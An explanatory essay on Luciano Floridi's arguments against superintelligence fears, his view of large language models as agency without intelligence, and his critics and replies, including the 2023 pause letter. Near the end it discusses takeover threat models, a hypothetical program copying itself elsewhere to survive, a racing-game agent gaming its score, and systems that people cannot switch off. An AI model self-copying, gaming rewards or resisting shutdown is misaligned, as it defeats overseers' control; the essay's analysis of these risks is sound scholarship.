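# Luciano Floridi's "AI as Agency Without Intelligence" and his rejection of superintelligence fears

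## Floridi's case against superintelligence fears before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher of information who taught for many years at the University of Oxford. He now works at the University of Bologna and at Yale University, where he directs the Digital Ethics Center. He is one of the best-known academic critics of the fear that AI will become a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and will then dominate humanity. He has argued against this fear since at least 2015, and in 2023 he stated the best-known version of his view, that AI systems act successfully without any intelligence.

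The modern fear of superintelligence goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Floridi quotes this passage near the start of *Should we be afraid of AI?*, his May 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon.

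Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was hopeful about such a machine and thought that human survival depended on building it early. He expected it too soon. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quotes an early guess of his that it would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

Half a century later the idea had famous backers. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Bill Gates said he was concerned, and Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the academic case in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014.

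### The two churches

In spring 2015, Floridi published a polemic, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. H.A.L. stands for "Humanity At Large", which he takes to be the real problem. He sorts the people who argue about AI into two "churches" that disagree about "true AI", his name for machines with real, human-like intelligence, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner are not true AI in this sense.

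The believers are the Singularitarians, after the "singularity", the moment when superintelligence arrives. Floridi ascribes three dogmas to them:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its domination.
3. People alive today have a primary responsibility to prevent the singularity, or to make sure that it is benign.

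Floridi calls the creed irrefutable, like all faiths, and "ludicrously implausible", and he criticizes three ways of defending it. Some people argue that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would be worse. Others argue only that a superintelligence could develop. He accepts this too, since nobody has found a contradiction in the idea, but he thinks this sense of "could" is far too weak to act on. He contrasts the claim that a person who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow with the claim "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Still others start from real troubles, such as job losses, and jump to a car with a mind of its own, without explaining how a mind would develop from the ability to park in a tight spot.

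Floridi accepts that superintelligence is logically possible and would be dangerous. His disagreement with Bostrom is almost entirely about how likely it is. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close reading of both men's texts, describes the dispute as one of plausibility against possibility.

The disbelievers, or AItheists, reason that AI is just computers, that computers are just Turing machines (Turing's abstract model of what a computer can compute), that Turing machines only manipulate symbols, and that manipulating symbols can never amount to thinking, knowing or being conscious. Floridi's example is the American philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed one of his books and accused him of believing in true AI. Floridi denied it and said that he agreed with much in Searle. He objects to the AItheists' further inference that AI, since it does not exist, can cause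 no problems and deserves no philosophical attention. He replies that digital technologies have changed privacy, friendship, politics and war, regardless of what goes on inside them.

This middle position is narrower than he makes it sound. He agrees with Turing that the question whether a machine can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but in the same paragraph he answers it by saying that our machines are not conscious or intelligent and do not know things as we do. A year later he argued for that answer in the same way as the AItheists. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, an article for the Financial Times, Floridi (2016) wrote that the champion chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show winner Watson are versions of the Turing machine, which has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions. He still differs from Searle and the other AItheists in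 holding that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", whereas they hold that it is impossible, but neither side expects it ever to exist.

### Why "utterly implausible"

Floridi's main reason, as he wrote in 2015, is that according to the best science of the day we have no idea how to begin to engineer true AI, not least because we understand so little about how our own brain and intelligence work. Good had started from nearly the same premise, writing that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. He offered a theory of the brain as a contribution and guessed that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

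Floridi's inference has a gap. If nobody knows what intelligence consists of, that is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for its arrival in machines and anyone who is sure it will not arrive, because both need to know how far existing methods fall short.

Floridi's other main target is extrapolation from computing power. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on growth of this kind when he predicted that AI would outstrip human comprehension and control by 2045. Floridi replies, first, that chips have physical limits, as Gordon Moore acknowledged. Second, growth that looks exponential may turn out to be sigmoid, steep at first and then flat. He illustrates this with a joke from The Economist that turkeys, which grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, will be as big as people in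 150 years. Third, Moore's law is about computational power, which is not intelligence. He told readers of the Financial Times that his Roomba will clean the floor better and better but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

Floridi's argument about intelligence has held up better than his argument about chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* cites an estimate that the computing power used to train a single AI system doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is a 300,000-fold increase, where Moore's law would have given a sevenfold one. Companies had far more money to spend on computing, so a limit on transistors per chip did not limit training to the same extent. The entry states that it is a mistake to identify intelligence with processing power, but also that most progress in AI can readily be attributed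 to faster processors, larger storage and higher investment. This makes intelligence and processing power harder to separate than Floridi suggests.

He also denies that present successes bring true AI any nearer. Climbing to the top of a tree, he says, is the end of the journey, not a step towards the moon. He argues that machines do well because people have "enveloped" the world in devices and data that suit them, as a car maker builds a factory around its robots. This explains a great deal about the machines of 2015, and his later account of agency developed from it. As an argument about the future, though, the tree analogy assumes what he needs to show, that further progress of the same kind will never produce intelligence.

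In the Aeon essay, Floridi also appeals to mathematics. New Savanna's *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017), a blog post with long extracts from the essay, quotes him on "undecidable" problems, for which no algorithm can always give a correct yes-or-no answer. The mathematics is sound, but it does little to support his case, because Good's machine has to outdo human beings, which doesn't require solving problems that no algorithm can solve.

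### The replies of 2016

In his Financial Times article of 25 January 2016, Floridi disputed Musk's claims that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and humanity's biggest existential threat. "Luckily, Mr Musk is mistaken," he wrote. He also argued that there had been "no progress" on the Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He cited the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, where a judge had asked the winning program what was too small if a car did not fit in a parking space because it was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia.

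A week later, the technology news site The Next Web published an angry reply, *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016). Much of it is abuse. Its central claim is that something that hasn't happened yet still could. That is true, but by itself it is no reason for concern, since it applies equally to events that nobody should plan for. The writer's positive reason for concern was Moore's law, which Floridi had already answered. The reply was stronger on the evidence. The writer pointed out that the parking exchange came from the 2014 competition, not the 2015 one, and that the program in question had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity, so the claim of "no progress" was too strong.

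Aeon itself published a calmer case for concern later that year, by Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who was academic director of two research centres on AI and existential risk. *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* does not mention Floridi, but it contradicts his most important premise. Price wrote that recent decades had brought real progress in understanding the mechanisms of intelligence, biological and otherwise, and that AI had become so useful that huge investment would continue to drive it. He reported that most specialists thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not within the century. He argued that humanity would have to get the transition right the first time, and that only a "peculiarly insouciant optimist" would wait and see.

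Like Floridi, Price cites Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". This remark fits poorly with Floridi's use of Turing. Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think because he found it badly framed, but he still expected such machines to be built.

Price's essay also has a weakness in relying on a survey of expert opinion. Floridi had collected failed predictions by experts, including Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be solved in two years, and he could have added Good's missed dates. But forecasters' poor record makes the future less certain whether one expects superintelligence or not.

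### The 2022 paper

*Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) repeats most of the Aeon essay, often word for word, and sharpens it. Floridi now says that smart technologies have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that gradual growth won't change this because adding zeros leads nowhere. He calls belief in the singularity "teapotism", after Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to take it seriously. The comparison puts the burden of proof on the believers. It is not entirely fair, because large companies are spending heavily to build superintelligence and nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit.

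Floridi's reassurance depends on there being no superintelligence at all, because by his own account even a distant one would justify alarm now. He scolds experts who say that true AI will "not yet" exist, or not for a long time. If that were true of a Terminator, he writes, "we should panic. Immediately." He thinks the right answer is "not now, not never", by which he means never, to the best of our knowledge. In his view, true AI is possible only in the sense that a calculation that would outlast the universe is possible.

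Floridi dismisses the precautionary argument by saying that anyone who thinks it better to be safe than sorry should also carry a wooden stake in case of vampires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which cites him among those who regard the singularity as a myth, argues instead that philosophers may be wrong about this, and that a risk with such enormous consequences merits discussion even at a very low probability. Floridi's comparison works only if superintelligence is about as likely as vampires, and he never gives a probability. Bostrom, whom Simeone quotes on this point, thought that refusing to give probabilities merely hides the uncertainty.

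Floridi also argues more forcefully in this paper that fears of superintelligence are a distraction. He writes that worrying about Hollywood scenarios is immoral while 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, and that climate change is the real "biggest existential threat". Regardless of how likely superintelligence is, this argument depends on whether attention to one problem takes anything away from the others, and he offers no evidence that it does.

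AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learnt to beat every human and every other program from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Floridi describes it as "like a two-knife system that can sharpen itself" and sees it as another case of agency without intelligence. But nobody had to understand how people play to build AlphaZero, which weakens his argument from our ignorance of the brain. The example also bears on Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that are better than people at designing machines. If machines can outperform people at task after task without intelligence, as Floridi insists, he needs a separate reason why designing machines should not be one of those tasks.

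### Forecasts and definitions

A few of these claims are forecasts that can be checked, and the clearest is a bet. Eric Schmidt of Google had said in July 2013 that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In 2015 Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the Loebner gold medal before 16 July 2018. None did, and in 2022 he reported that the bet had been safe. He was also right that machines would take over more and more tasks, though the Singularitarians expected that as well. The 2022 paper, which appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, contains a bolder forecast. It states that AI's failure at the Turing test, with programs "using tricks developed in the sixties", described the state of the art for "any realistically foreseeable future".

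The claim "utterly implausible" is much harder to test because Floridi gives no probability or date, and the "foreseeable future" keeps moving forward as time passes. He mocks Singularitarians for choosing dates too distant to embarrass them, but he is no less critical of Kurzweil, whose prediction of true AI by 2029 can at least be proved wrong.

Floridi's claim that machines have zero intelligence depends on how he defines intelligence, not on a forecast of what machines will do. If someone defines thinking as doing things better by processing more data, he says, "then we are having a linguistic debate". On those terms, no machine's performance could prove him wrong. He likewise treats passing the Turing test as necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence, so passing it would not prove that a machine is intelligent. He invites evidence from computer science that superintelligence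 is "even remotely plausible", but he does not describe what such evidence would look like.

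## The 2023 editorial: how a system can act successfully without intelligence

ChatGPT was a harder case for Floridi than a Roomba or a chess computer because it answered questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. On 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, he responded with *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023), a seven-page editorial in *Philosophy & Technology*, a journal he edits. It sets out his view of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and process text.

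Floridi opens by breaking texts down into simpler parts. The dictionary contains every text, except for the order of the words. The alphabet contains every word, strings of zeros and ones contain every letter, and two physical states, such as high and low current, contain every string. None of this is new, but he writes that the "revolutionary" idea is that AI now manages those physical states well enough to process text with extraordinary success, often with results that nobody can tell from human work.

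Floridi holds that LLMs "do not think, reason or understand", and that what they do is unrelated to what happens in the brains of animals or people. LLMs produce text statistically. They learn from their training text which words tend to go together, and write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, whereas a person thinks about what the words mean. Floridi gives no argument of his own that LLMs lack understanding, but cites an earlier paper by J. M. Bishop. He addresses superintelligence in a single clause, writing that LLMs "are not a step towards any sci-fi AI". He doesn't discuss catastrophe or claim that a system without intelligence must be safe.

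### Two tests of ChatGPT

Floridi tried the version of ChatGPT dated 30 January 2023. He asked for a summary of *The Divine Comedy*, and the result ran over 50 words and called the work an epic poem. Floridi objects that it is a tragedy, "as Dante himself suggested". This correction is odd, since Dante called it a comedy. Floridi still thought the summary was better than a mediocre student's. He advises teachers to have students check and correct such texts. He argues that people really know a topic when they can improve its Wikipedia entry, which ChatGPT can increasingly write.

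Floridi also asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer must be Laura, but ChatGPT missed this. Floridi calls its reply "kindly idiotic" and takes it to illustrate the limits of a mechanism that processes text statistically without understanding it. He adds that LLMs make up references, get facts wrong, and make mistakes in simple arithmetic and trivial inferences. He also considers them brittle because they fail suddenly and completely, and cites Google's chatbot Bard, whose wrong answer in a demonstration cost the company over $100 billion in stock market value.

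These failures support Floridi's argument less than he suggests, so his case has to rest on how LLMs work. He admits in a parenthesis that he should say the answer about Laura "was" idiotic, because most such errors disappear once people have found them. If a wrong answer shows that a system understands nothing, a right answer should be at least slight evidence that it understands something, and Floridi doesn't allow that. His own slip about Dante also shows that people who understand a subject can make mistakes about it.

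### Parrots, students and a new kind of agent

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Floridi finds the label only partly apt, because parrots have real intelligence and because LLMs restructure their training text into something new rather than just repeating it. He prefers to compare LLMs to autocomplete, or to the lazy students he tutored at Oxford, who pieced together a coherent essay from a dozen recommended readings without understanding much.

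Floridi expects AI to affect society enormously. He mentions copyright lawsuits, plagiarism, environmental costs, job losses, and the contractors in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful content for ChatGPT. He also foresees "confederated AI", in which AI systems fit together like Lego bricks, with an LLM as the bridge between them. ChatGPT could, for example, pass mathematical questions to Wolfram Alpha, which can calculate. This is a significant concession, because it means that the weaknesses of an LLM on its own don't limit what people can build with one.

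Near the end, Floridi calls ChatGPT "a form of agency never seen before". OpenAI had improved on GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outputs and adjusts it to produce more of them. Floridi concludes that such a system can succeed and improve without being intelligent. In the past, he writes, people dealt with animals and with what they believed to be gods and spirits, and now they have to deal with agents of their own making. He writes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence", and his Latin phrase for this is *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. He expects people to become "shepherds of AI systems".

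### What counts as an agent

The editorial does not define agency, and readers noticed within days. On the email list Humanist, James Rovira (2023), in *followup*, praised the article but asked what the word meant. Tim Smithers (2023) joked there that the article itself already has agency in the abstract, where it "discusses", "argues" and "concludes", and asked whether such a broad notion could mean much.

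Floridi did have a definition, in a much older paper that he cites in passing. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, describe an agent as a system that has states and rules for moving from one state to another. They give three conditions:

1. Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
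3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Let *s* be a system's state, *i* its input and *f* the rule that gives its next state, so that *s′ = f(s, i)*. The state of an interactive system depends on *i*, the state of an autonomous system can change without any input, and an adaptable system can change *f*.

None of this requires a mind. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features someone chooses to describe it by, so the same machine can be an agent at one level and not at another. The purpose of the 2004 paper was to develop a "mind-less morality", so Floridi already held, almost twenty years before ChatGPT, that a mindless program could do evil. The paper sets a threshold for a system's behaviour and calls the system evil if any of its actions violates that threshold, whether or not it has mental states.

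He now puts the conditions more informally. An agent interacts with the world, learns from the results and can change its own rules. On this account an LLM stands between a river and a human being:

| | River | LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts with the world | Yes: it carves its valley | Yes: it answers prompts | Yes |
| Learns from the results | No | Yes: in training, from feedback on its answers | Yes |
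| Changes its own rules | No | Yes: training alters how it turns prompts into answers | Yes: people revise their habits and aims |
| Understands what it is doing | No | No, according to Floridi | Yes |

The informal version defines autonomy as self-regulation, which is close to what the 2004 original called adaptability. In 2004, autonomy meant changing state without a stimulus. The difference matters because a plain chatbot does nothing until somebody types. It fails the 2004 condition if we consider each conversation separately, but passes if we consider it as part of a program that keeps prompting it.

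The middle column has another problem. An LLM's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, normally stay fixed while people use it, and they change when a company retrains it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) made a similar objection in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, two days after the editorial appeared. He described ChatGPT as "a hugely expensive real-time engineering exercise" that firms with billions of dollars at stake monitor and direct, rather than a free-standing system that improves in a self-directed way. Floridi could choose a level of abstraction that includes the training, but then the system that learns would include the engineers and would no longer be free of intelligence.

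His claim of novelty is also open to doubt. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Francesco Striano notes that plants also solve problems, and says that whether this is intelligence probably depends on the definition. If plants act successfully without understanding anything, LLMs are not the first agents to do so, though they are the first that can write essays.

### The jigsaw and the dishwasher

Floridi bases his denial that AI is intelligent on an argument by John Searle. In Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese receives Chinese characters through a slot, looks them up in a rulebook and passes out the characters it prescribes. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules (syntax) is not enough for meaning (semantics). Asked in an interview published by Public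 Seminar (2025) whether this criticism still stands, Floridi answered, "Absolutely."

Floridi illustrates how a system can succeed without intelligence using a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. A person and an AI put it together from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees the picture and looks for sky, buildings and books. The AI sees only the white backs of the pieces and fits them together by shape, through millions of computational steps. To anyone watching from the front, the AI seems to know what the picture shows.

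His other example is a visitor who finds clean dishes in Floridi's kitchen. The visitor cannot tell whether Floridi or the dishwasher cleaned them, but that doesn't mean the two are the same kind of thing or work in the same way. Likewise, he says, we can infer "nothing" about the process behind a text from the fact that a person could have written it.

The dishwasher example shows that equal output doesn't prove an equal process. It doesn't show that the process behind an LLM lacks understanding, because if output isn't evidence about the process that produced it, it can't be evidence against understanding either. To reach that conclusion, Floridi needs Searle's premise that a process which is statistical at the bottom can't amount to understanding at the top. The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reject this reasoning in *Transforming Agency* (2024, last revised March 2026).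 They point out that a human being can also be described, at the level of neurons, as a collection of dumb probabilistic processes, and they argue that what matters is how the processes are organised.

The jigsaw analogy has its own weakness. The shapes of a jigsaw's pieces already determine where everything goes, so the picture is redundant, but ordinary conversation has no single predetermined arrangement. If the statistical form of language is still rich enough to produce sensible answers to new questions, that form must reflect a lot of what we call meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros describe, but don't share, the view that an LLM that has absorbed enough of this structure has a model of the world and draws inferences from it. Floridi assumes this view is wrong when he describes the pieces as blank and white.

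It is also unclear how much semantics Floridi thinks intelligence requires. In the interview he says that dogs, cats and birds have "some level" of semantics, but that only humans have it in the strong sense of using language to make sense of the world. Yet he doesn't deny that animals are intelligent, and elsewhere he says that AI does not even remotely resemble the intelligence of a mouse. Lacking semantics in the strong sense can't be what makes LLMs unintelligent, because mice lack it too. He would need to say what mice have that LLMs lack, and his remark that he has counted more than twenty kinds of intelligence doesn't identify it.

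Floridi regards "artificial intelligence" as a contradiction in terms, but he expects people to keep the phrase, just as they speak of horsepower without believing there are horses in the engine. His opponents can also use this comparison. Horsepower measures an engine's power, and a 200-horsepower engine outpulls any horse. If "intelligence" came to mean a measure of what a system gets done, an LLM could have a great deal of it.

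### Why agents without intelligence succeed

People who do things without intelligence usually fail, for example by breaking the dishes or crashing the car. Floridi credits the machines' success partly to algorithms, data and sensors, but mostly to the people who have organised the world around what machines can do, which his earlier essays call "enveloping". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work again uses the example of the dishwasher, which succeeds because it works inside a closed box that suits it. A driverless car relies on satellites and white lines in the same way, and Floridi says it would fail on an open track in the countryside.

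Floridi warns that if a city such as Rio de Janeiro rebuilt its streets for driverless cars, the planners might forget the residents, who would still have to live there with their dogs and their playing children. He wants people to remain the purpose of the technology and not become an obstacle to it.

The explanation fits cars better than LLMs. People wrote the world's books and websites for one another, not for ChatGPT, and LLMs turned out to be able to use them. But people have since started to adapt the digital world to LLMs. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the internet to an assembly line for language, and they mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 to connect LLMs to outside tools and services. If Floridi is right about why machines succeed, each such connection extends what LLMs can do without making them more intelligent.

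### Are LLMs intelligence-free, and are they agents?

Maud van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes both parts of Floridi's claim that AI is agency without intelligence. She argues that "without intelligence" is wrong because an LLM doesn't produce a meaningful text alone. A user has to write a suitable prompt and judge the result, as Floridi tells students to do. The agent is therefore the user and the LLM together, with the user in charge, and this "collaborative agent" does not lack intelligence.

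But she grants that the LLM generates its part of the text without understanding, which is most of what Floridi claims. The LLM may need a person to prompt it, but a dishwasher also needs someone to load it. Her argument was stronger in 2023, when people typed a prompt and read the answer, than it is now that LLM-based agents carry out long tasks after a single instruction.

Van Lier argues that Floridi's notion of agency is too broad to explain anything. Floridi and Sanders start from the idea that an agent is any system that produces an effect on its environment, and they say that in this sense there is "no difference between Jan", their example of a human being, "and an earthquake". Van Lier asks why one shouldn't just call both causes. Her objection to the starting point is fair, but she overlooks the three conditions, which an earthquake doesn't meet because it can't change its own rules.

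She proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It behaves in stable patterns that depend on its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them. She doesn't decide whether LLMs qualify. Their output is partly random and partly predictable, as her definition requires, and one could regard their training as a personal history. But she asks whether an LLM can settle anything without a prompt, or choose not to answer.

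Barandiaran and Almendros do decide, and their answer is no. They require three things of an agent, and their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

- It must produce and maintain itself as an individual. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas people build and maintain an LLM.
- It must have norms of its own. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive, whereas engineers choose the measure of error that shapes an LLM, and nothing is at stake for the LLM itself.
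- It must be the source of its interaction with the environment. An LLM mostly reacts to prompts, but it meets this condition in part when engineers give it memory, tools and a loop in which it prompts itself.

They conclude that an LLM is a "library-that-talks" and that Floridi has it backwards. In their view, LLMs are better understood as "(collective) intelligence without agency", because they use the intelligence that millions of people have left in text. They add that calling LLMs agents misplaces our own agency and responsibility. They also complain that Floridi never properly justifies his claim that LLMs lack intelligence, and they are right about the editorial.

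Floridi agrees with Barandiaran and Almendros that LLMs have no purposes of their own, and they differ mainly over what to call a system that gets things done without any. In *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of his recent book, Giorgia Montanucci (2026) reports that he keeps the three conditions for agency from 2004 but sets human agency apart by intentionality, consciousness and the capacity to determine one's own purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros require something like this last capacity for a system to be an agent at all. They also accept that LLMs with the right extensions might already deserve the name "autonomous agent", if the term only means a system that efficiently completes a sequence of tasks.

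Their more serious worry is that calling LLMs agents puts them on a path towards having minds, since minds in nature, they write, came from the evolution of agency and not from playing chess. A University of Michigan working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), likewise treats agency as central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems. Floridi says that LLMs are a new form of agency and also that they are no step towards true AI. If intelligence develops through agency, he can't simply assume the second claim. He would have to show that this kind of agency does not lead to intelligence.

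### The 2025 defence

Hong Yu Wong (2025) complained that Floridi, among others, simply assumes that artificial systems are agents. This is true of the editorial, though not of the 2004 paper. Floridi defended the idea more fully in 2025, again in Philosophy & Technology, calling it the "multiple realisability of agency". Philosophers of mind have long used "multiple realisability" for the idea that very different physical systems can have the same mental state, so that an octopus could feel pain although its nervous system is unlike ours. Floridi argues that agency, too, can be realised in several ways, and that human agency is only one of them.

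According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which builds on this work, Floridi uses "Artificial Agency" for a kind of agency distinct from the purposefulness of organisms, the determinism of mechanical devices and human intentionality. This answers critics who fault LLMs for lacking something that people or bacteria have, because his view expects that difference. He also proposes, in Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture on the same theme, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, that we stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agency it has.

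This defence raises the question of why intelligence, like agency, can't exist in a machine that works quite differently from a human being. Multiple realisability began as a thesis about minds, and many of its supporters would say that anything that functions as understanding is understanding. Floridi accepts this reasoning for agency but rejects it for intelligence. His position is consistent because his three conditions for agency concern what a system does, while he uses "intelligence" to describe how the system does it. But if intelligence is defined this way, lacking it doesn't limit what an agent can do, including the harm it can cause.

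## His response to the pause letter and the extinction warnings of 2023

Floridi's editorial came out on 10 March 2023, before the year's two famous warnings about AI. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. By 5 May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Huw Price, who had made the case for concern in Aeon in 2016.

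The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, on 30 May. It says that preventing human extinction through AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause or other measure. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had not signed the pause letter and, as Fortune (2023) reported, had criticised it for lacking technical nuance.

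Floridi responded to the pause letter within days, in an interview with Adele Sarno for HuffPost Italia. He posted a machine translation on his blog, The Philosophy of Information (2023), and the trade association BIIA reprinted it. He called the letter "a bad soup" of good, trivial, wrong and science-fictional things, and said he certainly wouldn't sign it. Italy's data protection authority had just blocked ChatGPT, and he opposed that too. He wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself.

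He does not seem to have commented publicly on the extinction statement itself. But later in 2023 he spoke at length about warnings of this kind to three Brazilian philosophers, Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*. The journal Filosofia Unisinos received the text on 30 October 2023, and Floridi had by then moved to Yale, so the conversation probably took place between that summer and late October. He complained of "businesspeople and some AI experts" who call AI a real threat, which describes the statement's signatories well. He had four arguments against them:

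1. AI systems have no intelligence, so they cannot take over the world.
2. The people who issue the warnings offer no experiments, no margin of error and no timeline.
3. They profit from the alarm.
4. The fear distracts everyone from harms that are happening now.

### The letter and the people who signed it

In the Brazilian interview, Floridi summed up the pause letter in four short phrases. Only some of them match what the institute wrote.

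| Floridi's paraphrase | The letter |
|---|---|
| "the singularity might be coming" | The word does not appear, but the institute asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" |
| "we are all at risk" | AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" |
| "block everything" | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and explicitly no pause in AI development generally |
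| "regulate it" | New regulators, audits, liability for harm and ways to trace AI-made material |

"Block everything" is an inaccurate description of the pause letter. In April, Floridi had also suspected that some of the people behind the letter wanted to promote self-regulation and delay legislation. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's call for new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium. He was right that the Future of Life Institute ignored the laws already in preparation and the environmental impact of AI.

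He described the signatories as strands of a rope. Some wanted fame, some believed in the danger, some thought the letter was better than nothing, and some clicked "sign here" without thinking twice. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories about their reasons. They sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another, who was anonymous, had not read the whole letter.

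Floridi had guessed well about the variety of motives. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, but it suggests that nobody should assume all the thousands of signatories believed AI may destroy humanity. The interviews fit his charge of hypocrisy much less well, since the people interviewed wanted developers to be more careful, regulators to act and the public to pay attention. Many worried most about disinformation, manipulation, fraud and concentrated power, which are close to the problems Floridi told HuffPost were the real ones.

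### From "no intelligence" to "no catastrophe"

Floridi never sets out his main argument step by step, but his remarks imply something like this. AI systems have no intelligence, and without intelligence a system can do only the narrow task its makers built it for. Taking over the world would require competence at many things, so no AI system can do it.

Floridi's example is a program that beats everybody at chess. If the fire alarm goes off, a person stops playing and leaves the building, but the program "keeps playing chess until it is burnt to the ground". He says it has no other "skill or understanding or context".

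That phrase combines understanding and general competence, although a system could have one without the other. Understanding means knowing what a fire is and why it matters, while general competence means doing well in many different situations. The chess program has neither, so it can't show that a system without understanding must also lack competence. It stays in the burning building because its only inputs are chess positions and its only outputs are chess moves. An engineer could add a smoke sensor and a rule for copying the program to a computer in another city, which would let it survive the fire without understanding any more than before.

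LLMs widen the gap. If someone asks ChatGPT what to do when the alarm rings during a game of chess, it says to leave. Floridi would reply that it doesn't understand its own answer. But ChatGPT has more than a single skill, and companies now build agents that act on such answers.

Floridi himself gives a reason to doubt that competence needs understanding. He told the Brazilian philosophers that "you can do syntactically what we would be doing semantically" when explaining how a machine could assemble a jigsaw from the blank side. If machines can handle jigsaws, poems and parking without understanding, he needs to explain why they could not also persuade people or break into computers without it.

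The best-known academic accounts of the danger do not require a machine to understand anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, as greatly exceeding human beings in virtually every domain that matters, and leaves open whether such a system would be conscious. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised on the pause letter, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Floridi calls roughly the same thing successful agency, so the two could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

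In these accounts, the trouble starts because people cannot list everything they care about, so the objective they give a machine leaves some of it out. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec, "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for". They give the example of a program that has to maximise its score in a racing game and drives in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, without making progress along the course. A system with more power over the world could go wrong in more ways, and it could pursue almost any objective better if it had more resources and people could not switch it off.

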